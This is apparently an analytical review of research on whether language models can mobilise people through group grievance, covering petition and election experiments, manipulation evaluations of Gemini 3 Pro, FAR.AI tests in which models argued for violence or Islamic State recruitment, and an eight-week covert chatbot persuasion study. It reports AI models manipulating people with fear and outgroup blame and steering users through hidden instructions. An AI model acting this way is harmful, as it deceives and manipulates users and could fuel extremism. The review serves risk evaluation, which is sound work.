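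With access to the tool, the typical petition grew from 110 words to about 165 and used a more varied vocabulary. Readers who assessed a sample rated petitions written with access to the tool as considerably more persuasive. But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points (with a margin of error of about three points). People who wrote petitions both before and after the tool arrived showed the same pattern, so it did not seem to have attracted less committed campaigners.

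This does not contradict the conversation experiments. The tool used a model from 2023, and it wrote text for campaigners rather than talking to potential signers. More than half of the petitions written with access to the tool seem to have used it, so the result is not simply due to people ignoring it. Corpus and colleagues also found that petitions became more alike, which may have put readers off. The text may also not have been the main obstacle. Only 28% of petitions on the site reach ten signatures, and a campaigner who cannot find ten willing people would probably benefit more from someone sharing the petition than from better text.

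## Do language models appeal to group grievance, and does it work?

The petition experiments left open whether a model would invoke a group grievance if it had the choice, and whether doing so would get more people to act. A model's propensity is how often it makes such attempts, and its effectiveness is how well they work on people.

A model can be willing to appeal to group grievance but unpersuasive when it does, or reluctant but persuasive. Suppose an extremist asks each of two models to recruit 1,000 people (all figures are invented). The compliant model tries 900 times and wins over one person, while the reluctant model refuses all but ten requests and also wins over one. They have done equal harm so far, but the reluctant model is more dangerous if its refusals fail. If it complied half the time, at the same success rate, it would win over 50 people.

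### Manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to manipulate people and how effective its manipulation was. The model was made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

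The 3,603 people in the policy experiments each considered a proposal from their own country, such as ending a tax break for private schools in Britain or making gig workers full employees in India. They rated their support from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read six cards arguing for one side. The others discussed the proposal with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one side. The model was also told to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, while with the other half its only added instruction was not to deceive anyone or make things up.

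A second language model then searched Gemini's responses for eight manipulative cues, such as false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means dividing people into an in-group and an out-group and attributing bad qualities to the out-group. Othering and maligning includes scapegoating, which means blaming a person or group without sufficient justification.

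Othering is the closest of the eight cues to an appeal to group grievance, but the two only overlap. A model can insult an outgroup without claiming that the outgroup has wronged anyone. A well-founded complaint, such as one against a landlord who has ignored broken heating all winter, would not count as othering because the blame is fair. Othering also doesn't include a promise that the group can succeed by acting together.

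The 8.8% figure is also not an estimate of how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use, because the researchers had told it to persuade someone. In conversations they ran with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative cues in 22.3% of responses when it was given only the goal of persuading the person, but in 1.9% when its task was to help the person decide.

All these percentages depend on how a model labelled cues. Its labels matched those of outside experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched those of human labellers only 57% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline responses. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact rates are uncertain.

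### More manipulation, similar results

After the conversation or the cards, participants rated the proposal again. They could then sign a petition anonymously and donate part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaigning organisation. The table shows the share of people in the policy experiments who signed and the share who donated.

| | Read cards | Gemini with only a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
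|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much further towards the side they already favoured | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The first row covers people who started out neutral or on the side the model or cards argued for, and the second covers people who started on the other side. Gemini outperformed the cards on every measure, though the difference in donations could be due to chance. Because the cards also argued for one side, comparing Gemini with them is a harder test than comparing it with a chat about an unrelated topic.

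Instructing Gemini to manipulate more than tripled the share of its responses with a cue. But signing was only about 1.5 percentage points higher than among people who talked with Gemini without those instructions, with a margin of error of about four points. This comparison is the study's best evidence on whether manipulation works, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about othering, which was only one of eight cues. Suppose, using invented figures, that the instructions added othering to an extra 20% of conversations and that it made people in those conversations five percentage points more likely to sign. Signing would then rise by one percentage point across the whole group, too small a change for this experiment to distinguish from chance. Other cues might also have put people off signing and cancelled the gain.

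Results also varied by subject. Gemini had its largest effects on how people would invest money and its smallest on which health supplement they preferred. When given only a goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference for a supplement. Results on railway policy may therefore not carry over to ethnic conflict.

### The correlation between blame and belief

Akbulut and colleagues also examined individual conversations and found that people were more likely to change their beliefs in the direction Gemini argued for if it had used othering, and less likely if it had appealed to fear or guilt. No cue correlated significantly with signing or donating. A simple reading would be that blaming an outgroup changes people's minds without moving them to act.

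But the researchers did not randomly assign individual cues. Gemini's use of them depended partly on what participants said. If a participant complained about greedy politicians, Gemini might blame politicians in reply, and the participant may already have been inclined to agree. Gemini might also turn to fear or guilt with a stubborn participant after other approaches had failed. Othering would then appear to work, and fear to backfire, even if neither had any effect.

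The choice of proposal could mislead in the same way. It is easier to find someone to blame when discussing private schools than when discussing high-speed rail. If opinions about private schools are also easier to change, othering will correlate with belief change even if it doesn't cause it.

The lack of a correlation with behaviour is also inconclusive. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, so someone who ended up against a proposal could sign only the petition against it. If the researchers counted signatures on either side, a conversation could turn an opponent into a supporter without changing the total. If they counted only signatures on Gemini's side, as their description of the measure suggests, some of the rise may have occurred because more people had changed sides and so saw that petition. Neither count distinguishes between getting existing sympathisers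 to act and winning new ones.

The researchers had also invented the organisations behind the petitions and donations, and participants could not leave the browser window to look them up. People may hesitate to give money to a group they have never heard of, however angry they are. But signing a petition anonymously takes almost no effort and avoids the disapproval from neighbours that deterred many people in Lebanon from signing.

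Comparisons between countries are another reason not to infer people's actions from their beliefs. In the policy experiments, Indian participants were more likely than British or American participants to sign or donate, even though fewer of them became firmer in their views.

Google DeepMind, which has set a risk threshold for harmful manipulation, acknowledges some of these limits. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's summary of the study, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company tests dangerous topics such as terrorism separately. It is also exploring ethical ways to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, since people may be easier to influence there. Many group grievances presumably involve such beliefs.

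### Willingness to argue for harm

Researchers cannot ethically try to talk real people into violence, but they can test whether a model would try. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) did this for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *It's the Thought that Counts*. One language model played a person who firmly rejected a statement, and the researchers told the model under test to change that person's mind. Another model judged whether each reply tried to persuade, whether or not it succeeded. It agreed with human labellers 84% of the time.

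The test uses 600 statements, from harmless opinions about food to calls for atrocities. The researchers call 100 of them "non-controversially harmful"; these advocate physical violence, mass murder, torture, human trafficking or the sexual assault of minors. In 2025, GPT-4o argued for 59 of these 100 but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for these statements in around 30% of cases, while several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, almost always refused.

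Gemini 2.5 Pro also tried to persuade a simulated person to join the Islamic State group, but this was an illustration. Recruitment to extremist groups is not one of the five kinds of harm the researchers scored, so there is no separate rate for it.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February 2026 and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of the harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time when set to reason only briefly before answering, and about 25% of the time when set to reason for longer. The setting made no difference to the other two models.

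A company can evidently change this tendency quickly. After FAR.AI shared its early results with Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts, but the rate rose again with Gemini 3 Pro. A score therefore applies only to one version of a model at one setting. FAR.AI does not appear to have published results for later models, but researchers can test them with Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the evaluation.

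Near-zero scores are reassuring about open calls for atrocities, but many dangerous campaigns make no such calls. For example, a request to invite worried parents to a gathering outside an asylum hostel need not mention violence. Most models in the 2025 test were willing to argue for politically controversial statements, so a model could refuse every harmful statement in FAR.AI's test and still help with the gathering.

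A model can also have a low propensity and still be persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments on political opinions with 19,145 participants, and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Claude's refusals may therefore prevent more harm than a less persuasive model's would, although a model that is good at changing opinions may not be good at recruiting for violence.

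Google's safety report found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it succeeded more. Kowal and colleagues think it probably did become more effective. They reply that the average odds of changing someone's beliefs had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, and that Google had too few participants to establish whether the increase was real. Their view is reasonable, but the margins of error are so wide that it is not much more than a guess.

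### Posing as a member of the group

None of the language model experiments described so far randomly assigned people to a model that told them their group was being wronged. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how well the appeal works when a model makes it. Two other projects did not test this either, but they used group identity more directly.

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 was more persuasive when it wrote as a member of the reader's political party. In late 2023, the researchers showed 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, short messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some messages with the language and beliefs of a Democrat, some with those of a Republican, and some without a role. A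 control group read nothing.

Overall, messages from the reader's own party had no significant advantage over messages from the opposing party or messages without a role. The estimates were all below two points on a 100-point scale, though the margins of error in some comparisons include an advantage of three or four points.

The test was weak because GPT-4 had instructions not to reveal its party openly. Readers correctly identified the party only 46% of the time, so many did not know that the writer was supposed to be on their side. Real influence campaigns can state their party openly, which the researchers note is known to be persuasive.

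A shared party did help with two of the six positions, adding 4.3 points to messages claiming that elections are rigged and 3.7 points to messages against vaccine mandates, compared with messages in the voice of the other party. Both positions can easily be presented as powerful people wronging the reader, so a shared identity may matter more when a message can appeal to grievance. But arguments for deportation can also appeal to grievance, and a shared party made no significant difference to them. Two results out of six are too few to support the idea, and the experiment measured only opinions.

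### Sympathy for another group

Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, used a chatbot to strengthen people's concern for a group most of them did not belong to. They ran two experiments in the United Kingdom, with 554 people each, and one in Kenya with 250.

In the most successful type of conversation, the chatbot asked people to imagine themselves as refugees, led them through scenes such as leaving home and arriving at a border, and asked what they thought and felt. Other versions encouraged empathy, interviewed people about their own values, or corrected misconceptions about refugees with facts. A control group talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs.

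The main outcome was a score from 0 to 100 that combined compassion, a sense of obligation and willingness to help. The table shows how much more this score rose among treated participants than in the control group, for the two experiments that measured people before and after.

| Conversation | United Kingdom | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining oneself as a refugee | 9.7 points | 12.6 points |
| Empathy | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |
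| Interview about one's own values | 2.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Correcting misconceptions | 1.1 points (could be chance) | 6.9 points |

Imagining oneself as a refugee also raised support for policies that help refugees, by about six points in both countries. This version took twice as many exchanges as the other three, which may explain part of its lead, but its effect on the main score largely held when the researchers controlled for conversation length. In the other British experiment, the effects were still positive two weeks later but no longer statistically significant.

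Bashardoust and colleagues argue that facts do little to change people's views of refugees because those views are tied to identity and a sense of threat. The British results fit this explanation, but in Kenya correcting misconceptions had the second-largest effect. Facts were also among the best ways to change opinions in the British petition experiments, so their effect may depend heavily on the issue and the audience.

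These conversations were about a group's suffering, as appeals to grievance often are, but they encouraged concern for an outgroup rather than anger at one. The same method might not work in reverse, by having people imagine themselves as victims of an outgroup. Imagining harm to one's own group may be easier than imagining life as a refugee, but it may also change people less, because they already see events from their own group's side.

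None of the conversations significantly changed how warm or trustworthy people thought refugees were, even when they made people more willing to help. This is slight evidence that a chatbot would also struggle to create contempt, the feeling most closely linked to support for violence, because a short conversation may change what people feel they owe a group more easily than what they think of its members. But people may learn to despise a group more easily than they learn to like it, and these experiments only tested attempts to improve attitudes towards refugees. They also relied on what people said about themselves, so they cannot show whether anyone went on to help a refugee.

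## Which persuasion studies capture mobilisation and which miss it?

Most persuasion experiments were designed to study opinions, so it is not a flaw that they leave questions about mobilisation unanswered. It becomes a problem when someone uses their results to judge whether a model could bring people onto the streets.

### Four studies of opinion

In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested whether a model could write political messages as persuasive as people's. In late 2022, 4,829 Americans rated a policy, such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, then read a short message and rated the policy again. Some read a message by GPT-3 or its successor GPT-3.5, others read one by a member of the public, and a control group read neutral text on another subject. The models' messages changed opinions about as much as the human ones.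 According to Noels and colleagues, about 94% of those who read a model's message thought a person had written it.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to test two established ideas, that messages persuade better when they suit the reader and when the reader has to think hard about them. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on politics in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view. Participants read a general message, read one tailored to them, or had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued its case or drew out their own doubts. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except that drawing out doubts had no clear effect on views about immigration. Neither tailoring nor conversation had a clear advantage over the general message.

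Argyle and colleagues kept explicit group references out of the messages because earlier research suggested that information persuades people only when they lack strong cues about the sender's group. This made sense for a study of how arguments work, but it removed one of the main tools an organiser would use.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined whether bigger models are more persuasive, how much extra training can add, and which strategies work best. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part, and the researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added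 only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. A month after one of the experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, come closest of the four to measuring mobilisation. They tested whether a model could influence voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and knew that it would try to persuade them. Before and after the conversation, they rated their preference between the candidates and how likely they were to vote, each from 0 to 100.

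In the American experiment, the models also had to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the rival's supporters from voting, for instance by arguing that a single vote makes no difference. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.6 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump model, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking with the pro-Harris model. Attempts to discourage the rival's supporters had no clear effect. In Canada, neither model clearly made its candidate's supporters more likely to vote, and in Poland only one of the two did.

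Lin and colleagues also found that the American models changed preferences mostly among opponents and raised the stated chance of voting mostly among supporters. The petition experiments showed a similar division, but in Lin and colleagues' study it came partly from the instructions, which had the models encourage only supporters to vote.

### Ten studies compared

The table compares these four studies with six from earlier sections. It marks an appeal as present only if the researchers built it into the message or the model's instructions. "Partly" means they asked for something close to it, or mixed it with other tactics. "Counted" means they didn't ask for it but looked for it in the conversations afterwards. Models may have made any of these appeals unprompted in the other studies.

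| Study | Outcome | Separate main results for sympathisers | Group identity | Injustice | Group efficacy | Blamed outgroup | Cost of the act | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Opinion | No | No | No | No | No | None | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Opinion, intention | None took part | No | No | No | No | None | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (707 issues) | Opinion | No | Partly | No | No | No | None | One month |
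| Lin and colleagues | Opinion, intention | Yes | No | Counted | No | No | None | At least a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (party role-play) | Opinion | No | Partly | No | No | No | None | No |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | Opinion, intention | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | None | Two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | Opinion, act | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Signature, up to £4 | No |
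| Hackenburg and colleagues (donations) | Act | No | No | No | No | No | Up to £1 | Four and a half months |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Opinion, act | For opinions only | Partly | No | No | Partly | Anonymous signature, up to £3 | No |
| Anspach and Draguljić (no language model) | Intention, act | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Signature, up to $1 | No |

Eight of the ten studies measured opinion, more than any other outcome. Four studies observed people acting, but no act took more than a few minutes or cost more than a few pounds, so even these acts required far less of people than a strike would. Four studies had a follow-up, but only the donation experiment used it to measure an act again.

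The columns for the appeals themselves have far fewer entries. Several researchers came close to invoking group identity. For example, one of the eight strategies in the study of 707 issues was to show participants that other people, especially people like them, agreed with the model's position. This invokes a group without claiming that anyone has wronged it. Lin and colleagues used two language models to check how much each conversation stirred up anger, but they did not randomly assign people to an angrier version.

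None of the ten studies combined identity, injustice and group efficacy, as an organiser normally does. Only Anspach and Draguljić appealed to group efficacy, and they did not use a language model. Only Akbulut and colleagues asked for anything like blaming an outgroup, and they mixed it with seven other tactics. The selection also favours studies that observed behaviour, so a table of the whole field would probably have more gaps.

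### Studies that need one more step

The petition experiments need the least change. Hackenburg and colleagues could add a ninth strategy, in which the model tells participants that someone is wronging their group and that together they can stop it. With 1,000 people per strategy, they would probably detect a difference of about six percentage points between this strategy and another, but could easily miss a two-point difference. They would also need petitions about the participants' own circumstances, such as a petition about rents for tenants.

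Lin and colleagues' American experiment included supporters, encouragement to vote and a measure of intention, but no record of whether participants voted. The researchers could check public voting records, as Bond and colleagues did for Facebook users, if participants gave permission. If 80% of people would vote anyway, the experiment would need about 6,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point rise in turnout.

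Akbulut and colleagues could learn more without recruiting new participants by dividing signatures and donations according to which side people started on, as they did with changes in opinion. They also asked people who agreed to sign the petition whether they felt strongly enough to write a short statement of support. Counting those statements would be useful because writing one takes more effort than signing. But they would need a new condition in which Gemini used only outgroup blame to find out what that tactic does.

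The experiments by Argyle and colleagues include almost no sympathisers, because GPT-4 argued against each participant's own view. A follow-up could have GPT-4 argue for that view with some participants, then offer everyone a petition. In the original experiments, the researchers also asked whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. Only the conversations about schools clearly improved these ratings. Asking the same questions after a message that blames an outgroup might detect some of the contempt that Tausch and colleagues linked to support for violence.

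Even the study of 707 issues could have measured action as well as opinion, by showing its nearly 77,000 participants a button to join a mailing list after their final rating. But finding a suitable organisation for each issue would have taken a lot of work, which is one reason researchers prefer ratings.

### How opinion scores mislead

A person who already gives a cause the highest rating cannot rate it higher, however much she then does for it. For the first part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten issues with moderate public support, partly so that ratings had room to change. That choice is good practice for measuring opinions, but an organiser would start with the people at the top of the scale.

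Ratings of intention have the same limit. In the American election experiment, the median participant put their chance of voting at 100 out of 100 before the conversation, so at least half could not report an increase. Lin and colleagues compared Harris supporters who had talked with the pro-Harris model with those who had talked with the pro-Trump model. Their stated chance of voting differed by 5.2 points among those who had started below 100 and by 0.5 points among those who had started at 100. For Trump supporters, the gaps were 4.0 and 0.8 points. The overall gap of about two points therefore understates the models' effect on people who started below 100. It also leaves out anyone who said 100 and then stayed at home, though a good organiser might have got them to vote.

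Dividing people by their first answers can create false effects unless researchers compare randomly assigned groups. In Canada, Mark Carney supporters who first rated their chance of voting below 100 rated it 5.4 points higher after talking with the pro-Carney model, while those who started at 100 rated it 1.2 points lower. Both changes could appear even if the model neither encouraged hesitant voters nor put off committed ones, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Someone at 100 can only go down, and someone whose first answer was unusually low will tend to go up. When Lin and colleagues compared all Carney supporters by which of the two models they had talked with, the difference was 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than two.

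Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a message raises support for a militant group by two points on a seven-point scale among 1% of people and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by only 0.02 points. If the changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

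Now suppose that those ten people also volunteer for the militant group, and that one person in a thousand would have volunteered anyway. The researchers could detect the effect by counting volunteers, with about 1,000 people in each arm of the study. They would need to see who volunteers, which is not easy with militant groups. If they can't, they could still improve an opinion survey by reporting both the average and the number of people who moved to the far end of the scale.

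Opinion scores may also rank models by the wrong skill. Chen and colleagues ranked models by how far they moved opinions on questions such as whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour. That ranking is useful to someone worried about referendums, but someone who used it to prevent riots might restrict the wrong model, because opinion scores predicted signatures poorly in the petition experiments.

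The same doubt applies to tests of how dangerous a model could become with extra training. In the study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. At each turn, this model chose from at least 12 replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The method also led the freely available models to make more factual claims. An extremist could use it too, but he would presumably train the selecting model on which conversations had produced recruits, so an evaluator can infer little from the nine-point result about how many more recruits he would gain.

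### The case for measuring opinions

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to measure opinions. A rating takes a few seconds and works for any issue, whereas a petition needs a cause, an organisation and a website. Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly have compared 19 models on 707 issues without ratings. Ratings on the same scale are also fairly easy to compare between studies. Signature counts are harder to compare because they depend on details such as the length of the form and, as the Lebanese experiment showed, whether signatories have to give their names.

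Opinion measures are also sensitive. In the petition experiments, they separated the eight strategies much more clearly than signatures did. In the study of 707 issues, researchers could detect that giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its effect. They might have needed far more people to find a difference that small with signatures. This sensitivity helps anyone studying how arguments work, but it is less useful for predicting action, because a precise measure of how well a model changes opinions can still be a poor measure of how well it gets people to act.

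The best argument for measuring opinions is that they matter in themselves when people vote, so an evaluator concerned with elections is right to start with them. In Canada, participants who had talked with the pro-Carney model were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked with the model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The pro-Poilievre model had a similar effect of 9.8 points. In the United States, the effects were about three points for Harris and two for Trump. These are only stated intentions, but most people who say they will vote for someone need no further organising. Winning over a rival's voter also changes the margin by two votes, while bringing out a supporter changes it by one.

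Opinions can matter for violence too, since a few attackers may depend on many people who approve of what they do. An evaluator could ask participants how strongly they identify with their group, how unfairly they think others treat it, whether they think it can succeed by acting together, and whether they feel contempt for the people it blames. These questions are no harder to ask than one about a carbon tax, and they are much closer to the psychology of collective action.

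If a model raised all four ratings, the evaluator would have a good reason to run a more expensive test of behaviour. Low ratings would not rule out that the model can mobilise people. The mailings in Michigan got people to vote by threatening to tell their neighbours if they stayed at home, and a model might likewise get supporters to act without changing their beliefs.

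## What does a study of single conversations leave out?

Researchers usually pay people to talk with a model once. Outside the laboratory, most people would ignore a campaign's chatbot, so these experiments may overstate how many people a model could mobilise. But people also look at what others are doing when they decide whether to join a protest, and an experiment on people alone at their computers doesn't measure how one person's decision affects another's.

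### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The episode illustrated a common fear that a company could alter its chatbot to steer what millions of users believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler form of such steering in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

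Researchers built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, and then the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks.

For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of paying everyone a regular sum without conditions. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of them, with 632 people, also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

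Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote, covert persuasion shifted the vote by one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money, and they paid participants for each week they held at least ten conversations. Even so, only a third had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, which nearly doubled the share.

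But rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations. If rarity were the whole explanation, these people would have moved by about 0.36. Rarity therefore accounts for roughly a twofold difference, and something else accounts for the remaining fivefold difference.

The covert messages were much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may also matter, because participants gave their final ratings immediately after the open conversation but might have read a covert message weeks earlier. The researchers planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

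Participants who received the version altered to persuade covertly also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made the persuasion stronger might sway more people, but it would be easier to detect.

The experiment gives strong reason not to multiply a laboratory effect by the number of chatbot users. It is much weaker evidence about mobilisation, because it measured only opinions on basic income and the chatbot's instructions did not include a group grievance. The chatbot also argued against participants' existing views, so it hardly ever spoke to sympathisers, who were the most likely to sign in the petition experiments. An organiser would look for sympathisers and could openly ask them to come to a march.

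A covert chatbot would probably have even fewer opportunities to raise many grievances than it had to raise basic income. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and the war in Iran in 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. A chatbot that kept raising immigration in unrelated conversations would soon attract attention, as Grok did.

### Reach, attention and effect

A simple formula separates the size of a campaign from the persuasiveness of its messages:

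extra participants = people reached × share who engage × effect on acting

A campaign reaches people when it puts the message in front of them, and people engage when they read it or reply. The effect on acting is the treatment effect among those who engage, so an effect of two percentage points enters the formula as 0.02. The table applies the formula to four campaigns, using invented figures.

| Campaign | People reached | Share who engage | Effect on acting | Extra participants |
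|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot messages strangers | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2 points | 200 |
| A chatbot twice as persuasive messages strangers | 1,000,000 | 1% | 4 points | 400 |
| The first chatbot reaches ten times as many strangers | 10,000,000 | 1% | 2 points | 2,000 |
| A union's chatbot messages its members | 20,000 | 20% | 5 points | 200 |

A paid experiment measures only the effect on whether people act, because the payment ensures that nearly everyone engages. An evaluator who multiplied the first chatbot's two-point effect by a million people would therefore predict 20,000 extra participants, which is a hundred times too many.

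Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments with Hackenburg, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach usually matters most. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The petition strategies fit this pattern, since they got fairly similar numbers of signatures. Hornik (2002) similarly argued that the success of public health campaigns depended more on exposure than on message quality.

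The argument is convincing for messages of the same kind, such as two advertisements, but less so for different kinds of contact. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation had about five times the effect of covert mentions on the people who received them. A campaign that replaced leaflets with conversations might therefore be much more persuasive. But it would have to find people willing to talk, and lower engagement could cancel some or all of the gain.

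The three terms also affect one another. A campaign that reaches ten times as many people will probably reach some who are less interested, so the share who engage may fall. The effect would be larger if those who choose to engage are sympathisers who need only a request, and smaller if they are committed activists who would have come anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in their comparison of models with expert persuaders had chosen to take part, and that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently.

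They also point out that persuasion by AI may displace other persuasion. If a union replaces its phone calls with a chatbot, the formula gives the number of people the chatbot brings out compared with no contact at all. The union's gain is that number minus the number its callers would have brought out. If the callers would have produced 150 of the 200 extra participants in the table, the chatbot has added only 50.

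Language models could increase reach as well as persuasiveness, because they make messages cheap to produce. But people still have to read the messages, and *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to see relatively little political news even if AI becomes widespread. Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion worked in practice, its effects should already be visible, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. That argument is reasonable for large shifts in opinion but weaker for small mobilisations, because hardly anyone would notice 200 extra people spread across a country's demonstrations.

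Repetition might make up for weak messages. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) argues that any one political advertisement is a tiny part of what a person sees in a lifetime, so advertisements with small individual effects could have a large effect together. The basic income experiment provides some evidence that effects don't simply add up. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The researchers also used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more.

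But even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks. Someone who discusses a grievance with a chatbot every evening would have far more exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

### People who watch each other

The formula assumes that each person decides alone. But few people want to be the only striker at a factory, and a rioter is less likely to be arrested in a large crowd. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens if people differ in how many others must act before they will. He called this number a person's threshold.

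Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else to riot. The person with a threshold of 1 has now seen one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second of law-abiding people.

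A message that lowers thresholds can therefore have a huge effect or none. In the second crowd, suppose a language model lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1. All 100 people now riot, 99 more than before. Suppose instead that the model lowers the thresholds of the 50 most reluctant people by one each. The average threshold falls fifty times as far, but still only one person riots. An experiment that measured the average change in willingness would wrongly make the second result look more effective.

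A message can also affect a crowd without changing the average response. Granovetter considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds are close together, only about six people riot. As they spread out, the number jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation reaches about 12.2. A message that made some people more willing to riot and others less willing by the same amount would leave the average unchanged but could push a crowd past this point.

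The chain reaction in the first crowd, however, depends on an unbroken sequence of thresholds, which real crowds are unlikely to have. Granovetter calculated what would happen if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% was equally common. In just over half of them, either nobody would riot or only one person would. When he simulated the first crowd with friends having more influence than strangers, the most common result was a single rioter. So a model might lower many people's thresholds without starting a riot.

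Macy and Evtushenko (2020) later found that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make the outcome of a chain reaction less sensitive to the exact make-up of the group. For instance, someone with a threshold of 2 might join on a whim after seeing one rioter, which would let the riot continue where it stopped in Granovetter's second crowd.

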